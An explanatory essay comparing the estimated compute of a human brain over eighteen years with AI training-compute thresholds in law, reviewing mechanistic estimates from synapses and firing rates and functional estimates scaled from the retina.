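# The compute of a human childhood as a benchmark for AI training thresholds

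## What is being compared: a brain's operations, a childhood and a training run

Childhood compute is an estimate of how many arithmetic operations a computer would need to match the work of one human brain from birth to adulthood. A common middle guess for the brain is 10^15 operations per second, and eighteen years contain about 5.7 × 10^8 seconds, so a childhood comes to about 6 × 10^23 operations. AI training is also measured in operations, and lawmakers have begun to set thresholds in that unit. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 operations. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. On these figures, the European threshold equals about 18 childhoods and the American one about 175.

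People have made such comparisons for decades. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, two early forecasters of AI, tried to predict when affordable hardware would match a brain. The guess of 10^15 is common today largely because of Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a survey for the grant-making foundation then called Open Philanthropy. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague there, applied the brain figures to training in the "lifetime anchor", the hypothesis that training a transformative AI takes about as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up.

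### The units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. Multiplying 3.2 by 1.5 is one FLOP. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of these operations a machine performs each second. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip, can reach 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At that rate, one A100 performs a total of 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

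Training compute is also a total, counting all the FLOP used to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. About a thousand A100s running at full speed would take a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. In practice they would take longer, because real training runs don't reach full speed. A childhood at 10^15 FLOP/s is equivalent to slightly more than three A100s running at full speed for eighteen years. Training a model also takes far more compute than using it once. Carlsmith's example is the image classifier ResNet-152, which needs about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and needed about 10^19 to train.

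An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A village of 500 people and a city of 50,000 differ by two orders of magnitude, and so do 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP.

### Why a brain has no FLOP count

A chip's maker can state its FLOP/s on a data sheet because the chip has circuits for floating-point arithmetic and a clock that sets their pace. A brain has around 100 billion neurons that exchange electrical pulses and chemicals, and nobody has found anything in it that does floating-point arithmetic. Carlsmith compares asking for a brain's FLOP/s to asking how many bricks there are in a steel bridge. That question has no answer as it stands, but one can work out how many bricks it would take to build a bridge that does the same job.

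The same is true of machines that engineers understand completely. The MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, has no floating-point circuits, so its literal rate is zero FLOP/s, even though it can run *Donkey Kong*. Placing it on a FLOP/s scale requires estimating how many FLOP/s another computer would need to do what the 6502 does.

Examining the parts more closely does not settle the matter either. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studied the Atari's chip the way neuroscientists study an animal's brain. Jonas and Kording had a simulation of all 3,510 of its transistors, accurate enough to run three commercial games, and could record or disable any part. When they disabled transistors one at a time, 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 others stopped all three games, and some proved necessary for only one game. The transistors in this last group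 do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that one game uses and another does not, so it would be a mistake to conclude that any of them is specific to *Donkey Kong*. The other standard methods that Jonas and Kording tried also found real patterns in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

A microprocessor is not much like a brain, but most of the differences make the chip easier to study, because it has one type of transistor, behaves the same way every time, and was fully accessible to the experimenters. If these methods cannot recover the workings of 3,510 transistors, we should not expect them to produce the operation count of 100 billion neurons. Any estimate of a brain's rate of operations therefore has to come from assumptions about which parts of the brain matter and how much arithmetic represents each one.

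### Enough, faithful and minimal

"The compute of the brain" can mean at least three different things, and arguments go wrong when they use a number for one as if it measured another.

It can mean the rate of computation that is enough to match the brain's performance, which is how "brain rate" is used in the multiplication above. Performance here means producing suitable outputs from given inputs, such as taking a paper submitted to a scientific journal and producing, within a week, a review as good as the average referee's. The machine need not be conscious or work like a brain internally. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough in this sense, given the right software.

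It can also mean the rate needed to simulate the brain's mechanisms, which depends almost entirely on how much detail the simulation has to include. Carlsmith reports that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that a model that lumps neurons into populations would need 10^15 FLOP/s, and one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules would need 10^43.

A brain's compute can also mean the fewest operations per second that any possible program would need to do what the brain does. No one knows this figure, and studying brains is a poor way to find it, because showing that a given rate is enough doesn't show that a lower one would fail. Similarly, an engineer might work out that 100,000 bricks are enough to replace a steel bridge, but nothing about the steel bridge rules out a design that needs half as many.

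Simulating a device can take far more computation than matching its performance. Byrnes (2023) gives an example in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. It can also get the same product by simulating a pocket calculator's chip, tracking thousands of transistors and wires from moment to moment, but this takes orders of magnitude more work.

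Hobbyists have measured the penalty for simulating the 6502 chip, which originally ran at about a million clock ticks per second. According to the NESdev Wiki's *6502* page, a program that modelled the chip transistor by transistor managed about a thousand ticks per second in 2010. Carlsmith assumes the host computer ran at about a billion ticks per second, so each simulated tick took roughly a million host ticks. The wiki page describes the host as perhaps two million times faster than the 6502, which would make the penalty about two billion, but clock speeds don't support so large a figure, so a million is the safer estimate. With better programming, the simulator *perfect6502* reaches a thirtieth of the original speed on a high-end processor of 2020. Such a processor ticks several thousand times as fast as the 6502 did, so the overhead is still around a hundred thousand host ticks per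 simulated tick.

Most people who want to play an old game use an emulator that imitates what the console does without simulating its circuits, which takes less compute. mGBA's *emulation accuracy* (2017), an article by the developers of one such program, describes ZSNES, a Super Nintendo emulator. ZSNES was wildly inaccurate, but many games ran on it almost perfectly, and for years many of its users thought it good enough. Its rival higan reproduced the console's timing tick by tick and became notorious for being slow. Players chasing record times did need accuracy, because any discrepancy matters to them. The compute needed for "the same performance" therefore depends on which tasks count and how exact the match has to be.

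Carlsmith uses the V100, an older Nvidia chip, to warn about estimates of the brain's compute. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock of about 10^9 ticks per second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Its real capacity is about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is too high by a factor of 200,000. That error is far larger than the gap between the childhood estimate of 6 × 10^23 FLOP and the 10^26 threshold. If counting synapses, the junctions between neurons, is like counting transistors, childhood compute could be much smaller than estimated.

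But the analogy does not justify any particular discount. Byrnes takes off a factor of about 100 on these grounds and admits to having no justification for that number. Someone writing a console emulator knows what the console is for and has its documentation, while neuroscientists mostly do not know what a given brain circuit does. A wiring diagram is also not enough to simulate a brain, as it was for the 6502. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had the map of their connections since 1986, yet as of 2020 no simulation behaved like the living worm across a wide range of situations. Engineers know exactly how each transistor in a chip responds to its inputs, but no one knows this for neurons. A model that leaves out something important will give too low a compute figure, even if it copies the wiring exactly.

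The minimum compute needed for a single task can be far below what the brain uses. Byrnes, following a remark by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, notes that a network with fewer than about 50 million parameters can play chess far better than any human, whereas a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses. But humans did not evolve to play chess. Christiano, whom Carlsmith also consulted, expects that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If so, the minimum for everything a brain can do would not be far below what the brain itself uses. The chess example doesn't settle whether he is right, because the minimum for the whole brain has to be enough for its hardest task.

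### What the count leaves out

A computer needs memory as well as operations. Ten V100s supply 10^15 FLOP/s, enough to match a brain on operations alone. But each V100 holds about 3 × 10^10 bytes of memory, and a brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith calculates that if every synapse takes one byte to record, storing them all would fill the memory of between 3,000 and 30,000 V100s.

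Byrnes thinks that counting synapses badly overstates the memory needed, and first estimated that an adult brain holds 10 gigabytes of useful information or less. After a reader brought up memory savants such as Kim Peek, who reportedly knew thousands of books almost by heart, Byrnes raised the upper limit to about 100 gigabytes, which would fit on four V100s. The difference between four chips and thirty thousand comes from the memory estimates, so a FLOP/s estimate doesn't help resolve it.

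Bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between memory and the arithmetic circuits, can be as tight a limit. The best graphics chips of 2022 could perform up to 10^15 low-precision operations per second but fetch only about 10^12 bytes per second from memory. Unless a program uses each byte about a thousand times, the arithmetic circuits stand idle. Brains seem to avoid this problem by storing and processing information in the same place, at the synapse. Programmers can also save memory by performing more operations. In a large brain simulation run by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, the connection strengths would have taken 10,000 terabytes to store, more than the machine had, so the program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith assumes that memory and bandwidth are adequate, which is reasonable for isolating one quantity, but it means that nobody can work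 out which chips are needed from a brain's operations per second alone.

A large model trained on little text and a small model trained on a great deal can take the same number of FLOP to train but have different abilities. Equal FLOP totals for a childhood and a training run would not show what data the child and the model had to learn from.

### Why lawmakers count training compute

Heim and Koessler's case for putting training compute in a statute, despite all that the count omits, is largely practical. A developer can work out a model's training compute in advance from the number of chips and the length of the planned run, whereas a test of dangerous abilities has to wait until there is a model to test. The company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. Compute costs money, so a high threshold spares small firms. Compute also roughly tracks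 capability. As training compute rises, models get better at predicting their data, following regular patterns that researchers call scaling laws, and better prediction tends to bring wider abilities. The link is loose, and it shifts as developers learn to get more out of each FLOP, so Heim and Koessler want thresholds to serve only as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. None of these advantages favours one threshold over another, such as 10^26 FLOP over 10^23. Heim and Koessler treat the right level as an open question, because a low threshold catches harmless models and a high one misses dangerous ones.

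## Estimates from counting synapses and signals

The mechanistic method estimates the brain rate by counting the signals that cross the brain's synapses and multiplying by the FLOP needed to model each one. Carlsmith multiplies three numbers: 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 0.1 to 1 signals per second at each synapse, and 1 to 100 FLOP per signal. The low ends multiply to 10^13 FLOP/s and the high ends to 10^17. Two of those four orders of magnitude come from the FLOP per signal, which nobody can measure directly.

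The method assumes that a neuron can influence the rest of the brain only through the signals it sends to other cells. A program that received the same signals and produced the same signals in response could replace the neuron, even if it left out most of the chemistry inside. The most familiar signal begins with a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down the neuron's output fibre. When the spike reaches a synapse, it can release chemicals that push the next neuron's voltage up or down. If that voltage crosses a threshold, the next neuron spikes too.

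### Counting neurons and synapses

Neurons are the easier of the two to count. Azevedo and colleagues, whose 2009 figure Carlsmith uses, found an average of 86.1 billion in the brains of adult men, give or take 8.1 billion. They used a method called the isotropic fractionator, which *All brains are made of this* describes. Researchers break up preserved brain tissue in detergent, which destroys the cells' outer membranes but leaves their nuclei intact. They stir the nuclei into an even suspension, count those in a small sample under a microscope, and stain them for a protein called NeuN to find what fraction came from neurons. A few kinds of neuron lack the protein, but they are too rare to affect the totals, according to *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, a study that used the method on carnivores. The method's results also agree with those of stereology, the older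 technique of counting cells in sampled slices.

About 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebral cortex, its folded outer layer. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies, which found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion cortical neurons. Within each study, some people had about twice as many as others. A factor of two is small compared with the other uncertainties in this calculation.

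Synapses are harder to count because they are only 200 to 500 nanometres across, visible only under an electron microscope, and begin to decay soon after death. A commonly quoted count for the neocortex, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex, is about 164 trillion (1.64 × 10^14). Carlsmith's range for the whole brain is 10^14 to 10^15, based on about 100 billion neurons and a neuroscience textbook's broader estimate of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses for the average neuron.

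The top of this range is probably too high. Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that thousands of synapses per neuron is right for pyramidal cells, the main type of neuron in the cortex, but not for the brain as a whole. The cerebellum has at least half of all neurons but a smaller share of the synapses. If the neocortex has 164 trillion synapses, the rest of the brain would need five times as many for the total to reach 10^15. The research group AI Impacts puts the total at 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14, and Byrnes prefers 10^14.

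### How often neurons fire

Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, or 100 hertz (Hz), but they do not sustain that rate. Recordings from living brains usually show rates between 0.01 and 10 Hz. Older estimates of the brain's computing power often assumed higher rates. Ralph Merkle assumed 10 Hz in 1989 and estimated 10^16 operations per second, and Nick Bostrom assumed 100 Hz in 1998 and estimated 10^17.

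Carlsmith relies most on an energy calculation that Peter Lennie published in 2003. Spikes use energy, and the cortex has a limited supply. Lennie estimated that this supply can sustain an average firing rate of 0.16 Hz, or 0.94 Hz if every assumption errs towards spikes using little energy. An average of 1.8 Hz would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith rounds Lennie's estimates to a range of 0.1 to 1 Hz.

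Recordings from patients suggest higher rates, and *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) cites averages of 0.5 to 4 Hz. Much of the discrepancy may come from how electrodes sample neurons. An electrode detects a neuron by its spikes, so the average omits neurons that stay silent during the recording. By one estimate, more than 90% of neurons in the visual cortex of cats are nearly silent. If electrodes in a patient missed nine neurons out of ten, and those nine rarely fired, a recorded average of 4 Hz would correspond to a true average of about 0.4 Hz. The right correction for humans is uncertain because the share of silent neurons varies between brain regions. But 4 Hz cannot be the true average for the cortex unless a spike uses at most half the energy Lennie estimated.

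Taking the patient averages at face value changes the estimate only modestly. Using 0.5 to 4 Hz instead of 0.1 to 1 Hz raises the bottom of the range fivefold and the top fourfold, giving 5 × 10^13 to 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

The calculation also needs a firing rate averaged over synapses rather than neurons, because a spike from a neuron with 10,000 outgoing synapses produces far more signals than a spike from a neuron with 100. This is one reason Byrnes favours 0.1 Hz. The fastest-firing cells in the cortex are small, so they add little to an average over synapses.

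If AI Impacts is right about the number of synapses, average firing rates between 0.1 and 4 Hz give between 2 × 10^13 and 1.3 × 10^15 signals per second. This range spans less than two orders of magnitude, even with the patient recordings included. The larger disagreements are about how much arithmetic each signal requires.

### The cost of one signal

In the simplest model, a signal takes one FLOP. An arriving spike adds the synapse's strength, called its weight, to the receiving neuron's voltage. Artificial neural networks use two operations per connection because they multiply the weight by an activity level before adding it. A spike either arrives or does not, so the multiplication is unnecessary. The addition can also be imprecise. Estimates of how many different strengths a synapse can have start at two, and one study found at least 26. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be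 precise enough, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32 bits.

A spike's effect on the receiving cell is more complicated than a single addition. Channels in the cell open and close over several milliseconds, so the effect rises and fades. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgets 40 FLOP for this, although two of the experts Carlsmith interviewed thought that a model could summarise the changing effect with little compute or leave it out. Synapses are also unreliable. Depending on the synapse, the chance that an arriving spike releases chemicals can be below 10% or above 90%. A computer can imitate this with a random draw that takes little compute, unless the brain controls the randomness in some elaborate way. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter considers that an open question. Carlsmith sets his upper figure at 100 FLOP, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves room for things he may have missed.

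All these figures assume that a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, often a thousand times a second. At one FLOP per update, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would then need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. A commenter on Byrnes's post reached 6.8 × 10^16 by multiplying 68 billion neurons by 1,000 connections and 1,000 updates a second. However, a large brain simulation that Ananthanarayanan and colleagues ran in 2009 updated neurons at every time step but synapses only when a spike arrived. Because the extra operations can be avoided, Carlsmith regards them as an engineering problem and leaves them out.

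### Deciding when to fire

A model of the brain must also compute when each neuron fires, which can take about as much computation as processing the signals at synapses. The brain has thousands of synapses for every neuron, but a synapse receives a signal only about once a second or less, while a program may have to check every neuron's voltage a thousand times a second.

The cost depends on the neuron model, as Carlsmith's estimates for 100 billion neurons show:

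| Model of a neuron | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's two-equation model | 13 | 1 ms | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10^17 |
| Deep network fitted to one neuron | 2 × 10^7 | 1 ms | 2 × 10^21 |
| Detailed model of the neuron's branches | perhaps 10^10 | 1 ms | perhaps 10^24 |

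The Hodgkin-Huxley model is a set of equations for the flow of charged atoms through a neuron's membrane. Carlsmith thinks it has more detail than the brain's performance requires, and he bases his upper figure for firing decisions on it. He bases his lower figure on the simple artificial unit. The resulting range is the same as for synaptic signals, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Adding the two together at most doubles the estimate, which is a small change compared with the 10,000-fold range. The compute required might also be lower than the table's figures. Paul Christiano proposed that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over many steps and then work out the whole pattern of spikes at once.

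Simple models do fairly well on neurons in a dish. They can predict 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal cells when experimenters inject a fluctuating current into the cell body. However, this method bypasses the dendrites, the branching fibres that receive most of a neuron's inputs and may do some of the computing.

### Deep networks fitted to single neurons

Dendrites carry inputs to the cell body, but they can also generate spikes of their own. In one set of measurements in living animals, these spikes were five to ten times as frequent as spikes in the cell body. If each branch processes its inputs before passing on a result, one neuron works more like a small network than a single unit.

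In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues investigated how large an artificial network must be to imitate a neuron. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell and trained networks to predict its spikes and voltage millisecond by millisecond. Accurate predictions required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. Carlsmith calculates that such a network performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for every millisecond of the neuron's activity, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 100 billion neurons, the total is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of his range. An A100 chip running at full speed could simulate only about 15,000 neurons this way in real time.

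Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, whose effects last a long time and depend on the neuron's voltage. When the researchers removed the NMDA currents from the model cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

The result is the best evidence for a much higher brain rate, but it is weak. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network could probably do the same job, so their figure is an upper limit for the cell they modelled. They also required very exact predictions. In 2018, Ujfalussy and colleagues studied another detailed model of a pyramidal cell, using inputs like those in a living brain. They predicted the cell's voltage with more than 90% accuracy by adding up the inputs and applying one nonlinear step, an operation whose output is not simply proportional to its input. Much of the extra computation may therefore reproduce details of a neuron's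 behaviour that the rest of the brain does not use.

The size of the network also does not show that a neuron can do everything the network can. A hurricane, for example, cannot do the work of the supercomputer that may be needed to predict it. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a living pyramidal cell a task that their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that simple models of neurons miss a great deal. Christiano told Carlsmith that he was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

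Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued to Carlsmith that dendrites should not add much compute. A simple neuron might add up 1,000 inputs and then apply one nonlinear step that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each add up 100 of those inputs and apply their own nonlinear step before passing the result to the cell body, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. Because dendrites branch like a tree, they cannot have more nonlinear steps than inputs, so the total in this example can rise at most elevenfold.

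But Amodei assumes that the program already performs an addition for every input at every time step, whereas Carlsmith counts only the inputs that receive a spike. At an average of 1 Hz, a neuron with 1,000 inputs receives about one spike per millisecond, so the additions take only about one FLOP per millisecond. If 100 branches each needed a nonlinear operation every millisecond, they would take hundreds of times as many FLOPs as the additions. Carlsmith's low estimate for dendrites therefore depends on neurons having few such branches or on programs not having to update them at every time step. He thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much compute firing decisions require.

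### Learning

Because the brain can learn new tasks, a machine that matches it needs enough computing power to learn them too. Learning changes the strengths of synapses, among other things. In Hebbian models, the classic account, a synapse becomes stronger or weaker according to the activity of the neurons it connects, and computing each change takes perhaps three to five FLOP. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the compute needed to run a network in Carlsmith's comparison. A more elaborate model by Benna and Fusi gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, which helps to stop new memories from overwriting old ones. This model might multiply the compute needed by 2 to 30.

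These compute requirements all fit within Carlsmith's allowance of 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, provided that synapses learn only when signals arrive. If every synapse instead needed a learning update every millisecond, learning alone would take at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. The compute required would also be higher if the brain adjusts its ion channels, as the neuroscientist Konrad Kording has suggested it may. These tiny gates in a neuron's membrane greatly outnumber synapses.

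Some forms of learning are too slow to need much compute. Over two weeks, adult mice lose and replace only 3% to 5% of their dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit. Byrnes also guesses that the vast majority of synaptic signals have nothing to do with learning. But other changes in synapses depend on differences of a few milliseconds between spikes, so learning in general may not be slow. No one knows which learning rules the brain uses, and Carlsmith counts learning among the largest uncertainties in his method.

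### Glia and other kinds of signal

The brain has roughly as many non-neuronal cells as neurons, most of them glia. Some glia process information, though neuroscientists long thought that glia only supported neurons. In zebrafish, glial cells called astrocytes detect when the animal's actions are not working and trigger a change in its behaviour. If modelling a glial cell took as much compute as modelling a neuron, including all of them would about double the estimate. A glial cell could require more compute than a neuron, since a single human astrocyte may influence two million synapses. But a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which makes it unlikely that glia do most of the brain's computing.

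Neurons also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding tissue and affect whole groups of cells. These chemicals can change how a circuit responds, so a model that left them out might fail badly. But the signals are slow and infrequent, so they may add little to the brain's FLOP count. For example, it may take several hundred spikes to release a single packet of neuropeptides, one group of these chemicals.

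Electrical synapses are harder to dismiss. They let current pass directly between cells, and one of Carlsmith's experts suggested updating them at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, each would need about a thousand times as many updates as an ordinary synapse firing once a second. Electrical synapses would have to be more than a thousand times rarer than ordinary ones to add little to the total. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists do not seem to regard them as central, which is a weak reason when the compute required depends more on the number of updates than on the importance of the signal.

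Zanichelli and colleagues write that the importance of electrical synapses, glia and chemical signals is poorly understood, and that most brain models still omit such chemical signalling. Some specialists have expected the necessary detail to require far more compute than Carlsmith's range. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, the consensus was that the level of detail needed lay somewhere between a network of spiking neurons, at an estimated 10^18 FLOP/s, and a model of the brain's metabolism, at 10^25. However, the participants were discussing how to copy a brain, which may take much more detail than matching its performance.

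### The case for a lower figure

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's three numbers and chooses the lower end of each. With 10^14 synapses, each signaling at a rate closer to 0.1 Hz than 1 Hz, the brain handles between 10^13 and 10^14 signals per second. At one FLOP per signal, that is at most 10^14 FLOP/s, about what one high-end gaming graphics card from 2022 can supply. Byrnes considers this a very conservative upper limit because it leaves out his hundredfold reduction for running the brain's algorithms directly instead of simulating neurons.

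Byrnes bases the figure of one FLOP per signal partly on a paper about dendrites in the cortex, which he summarises as "it's basically just some ANDs and ORs". Such simple logic would take much less than one FLOP. But he strongly suspects that dendrites do other things too, so the paper does not establish how much compute a signal takes. Byrnes also asks a narrower question than Carlsmith, namely how much compute it would take to run an AI that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. Such an AI could do without some brain functions, such as the sense of smell.

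Studies of simple nervous systems give some support to low estimates. In crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons produce the rhythms that control the stomach muscles. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit and found that very different settings could produce almost the same rhythm. A program could therefore reproduce the rhythm without copying the exact properties of one animal's neurons. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that its biological details help it switch smoothly between rhythms, which most computer models cannot do. A model that omits those details may look adequate only because its makers tested it on one rhythm at a time.

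Noise in the brain is another reason to favor a lower estimate. When Izhikevich and Edelman added a single spike to a large simulated network, the whole network's firing pattern changed within half a second. Real brains keep working despite constant small random shifts in spike timing, so they seem unlikely to depend on the exact time of every spike. A model that tracks only how often neurons fire would need fewer operations. Several experts told Carlsmith that noise should put an upper limit on the brain rate, but he did not find a way to calculate one.

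Another commenter on Byrnes's post accepted 10^14 signals per second but argued that a graphics card would need about 10^17 FLOP/s to process them. Graphics cards reach their advertised speeds only when they multiply full grids of numbers. Each neuron in the cortex connects to only a small fraction of its neighbours, so a grid with an entry for every possible connection between neighbours would have at least ten entries per real synapse, or 10^15 in total, nearly all of them zeros. Processing that grid 100 times a second would take 10^17 operations per second. The commenter added that a card would spend most of its time waiting for data from memory, so the job might take 100 cards.

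This objection weakens Byrnes's claim about a single gaming card more than his estimate of the brain's rate. Carlsmith's method assumes hardware without such overheads, and multiplications by zero don't affect the result. A brain model might need 10^14 useful operations per second and still require a machine that performs 10^17.

### A 2025 estimate of 6 × 10^18 FLOP/s

Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, estimate the brain's compute at 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than 60 times the top of Carlsmith's range. They simulated small groups of neurons and proposed that the brain stores information in repeating patterns of spikes, from which they estimated its storage capacity at 7.48 × 10^18 bytes. To convert this capacity into FLOP/s, they assumed that the brain goes through its entire memory every 50 milliseconds and counted one FLOP for every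 three 64-bit numbers (two inputs and one result).

The storage figure is so large partly because Ma and Guo let neurons distinguish moments separated by the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, which they treat as the physical limit. After a spike, a neuron in their model takes about 12 milliseconds to recover fully. Recording a moment within that period takes about 7 bits if it is recorded to the nearest tenth of a millisecond, and about 137 bits if it is recorded to the nearest Planck time. No known process in a neuron is nearly that precise, and noise can shift real spikes by whole milliseconds.

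Ma and Guo also assume that the brain's neurons form groups within groups, four levels deep, and that each level adds new patterns. Without this nesting, their estimate of storage falls to 8.24 × 10^15 bytes, even with the Planck time. Putting that number into their formula gives about 7 × 10^15 FLOP/s, well within Carlsmith's range. The nesting therefore raises the result about 900-fold, and Ma and Guo have not shown that real brains store information in this way. They support their figure by noting that it would put the brain at 79% of the energy efficiency that physics allows. But any lower figure would also respect that limit, so the limit does not establish that the brain comes close to it.

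Their other calculation, a version of the mechanistic method, multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per spike, about one for each synapse, and by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second. This gives 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The firing rate is the maximum possible, with each neuron firing again as soon as its refractory period ends, half a millisecond to one millisecond after the last spike. The most active group in Ma and Guo's own simulations fired at only about 340 Hz, and Lennie calculated that an average of 13 Hz would use more energy than the entire human body. With Carlsmith's rates of 0.1 to 1 Hz, the same multiplication gives 8.6 × 10^12 to 8.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

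## Estimates from scaling up the retina and the visual cortex

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. Researchers estimate how many operations per second the computer needs for that job, then multiply by how much larger the whole brain is than the part. This avoids having to estimate how many operations are equivalent to a synapse's activity. But the result is reliable only if researchers know what the part does, the computer does all of it, and the rest of the brain does about as much computation for its size as the part.

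The best-known estimate of this kind starts from the retina, a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About 100 million light-sensitive cells respond to the image, and two further layers of cells process their signals. Roughly a million ganglion cells then send the results to the brain as spikes along the optic nerve. Signals in the retina travel almost entirely in one direction. Experimenters can choose the light that goes in and record the spikes that come out, which is much harder to do for a circuit deep in the cortex. They also know broadly what the retina does, including detecting edges and movement, which robots have been programmed to do too.

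### Moravec's calculation

Hans Moravec, the early forecaster of AI, had written robot vision programs himself. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts from the million fibres of the optic nerve. Each one carries signals about a small patch of the image, indicating a difference in light between neighbouring points (an edge) or between one moment and the next (a movement). A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one such detection, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second. Matching it therefore takes

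10^6 patches × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second.

Moravec takes the brain's volume to be 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times that of the retina. Multiplying his estimate for the retina by that factor gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

Moravec first published this calculation ten years earlier, in his book *Mind Children* (1988), and his answer then was ten times lower. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that he used the same 10^9 for the retina but scaled up by the number of neurons, which gave 10^13. He later switched to scaling by volume because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and that switch accounts for the whole tenfold increase.

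The compute needed for each detection is the most reliable number in the calculation. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith interviewed, expected Moravec's figures for robot vision to be accurate. Some instructions only move or compare data, so an instruction is not always a FLOP, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties. The calculation uses ten images a second, which is roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate frames. As Moravec acknowledged in 1988, people can still detect flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. At 50 images a second, matching the retina would take 5 × 10^9 instructions per second.

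The factor of 100,000 is less well supported. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. That is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres, so the factor could be as low as 30,000. Sarpeshkar, whose figures Carlsmith also reports, puts its area at 2,500 square millimetres and its thickness at 0.16 millimetres. That makes the volume 0.4 cubic centimetres and the factor less than 4,000.

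Sarpeshkar's area must be too large, because an eyeball about 24 millimetres across has a surface area of only 1,800 square millimetres. But Moravec's area is much too small, because a retina lining just half of that eyeball would cover 900 square millimetres. If that retina had the thickness Sarpeshkar gives, the brain would be about 10,000 times as large as the retina, and Moravec's calculation would give 10^13 instructions per second instead of 10^14.

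### Choosing what to scale by

Volume is only one way to compare a retina with a brain. The table scales Moravec's estimate of 10^9 for the retina by the other ratios that Carlsmith collected. Volume gives nearly the same result as mass, because a cubic centimetre of nerve tissue weighs about a gram.

| Basis | Figures used | Brain ÷ retina | Operations per second for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
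| Neurons | 10^11 in the brain, 10^7 to 10^8 in the retina | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^12 to 10^13 |
| Energy use | Sarpeshkar's estimates of power use | 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 |
| Mass | 1,500 g for the brain, 0.02 to 0.4 g for the retina | 4,000 to 75,000 | 4 × 10^12 to 8 × 10^13 |
| Synapses | 10^14 to 10^15 in the brain, 10^9 in the retina | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 10^14 to 10^15 |

The results span three orders of magnitude, although every row uses the same estimate of the retina's compute. Even the ratio of neuron counts is ambiguous. Moravec's 1988 result implies a factor of 10,000, but his 1998 figures of 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain give 1,000. The higher factor requires leaving out most of the retina's light-sensitive cells.

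Anders Sandberg, who has studied how to emulate brains, objected to scaling by volume because retinal and brain tissue differ in structure and are under different constraints. He preferred to scale by the number of neurons. Moravec replied that evolution can produce a larger number of smaller neurons with the same energy and materials, so neuron count is a poor measure of the work neurons do.

Neither of them argued for scaling by synapses, which would be the natural choice if most of the brain's computation happens there, as the mechanistic method assumes. The synapse row comes out a hundred times higher than the neuron row because, on the table's figures, a neuron in the retina has about ten synapses and an average neuron in the brain has 1,000 to 10,000. However, Carlsmith did not know the source of Sarpeshkar's figure of a billion synapses for the retina.

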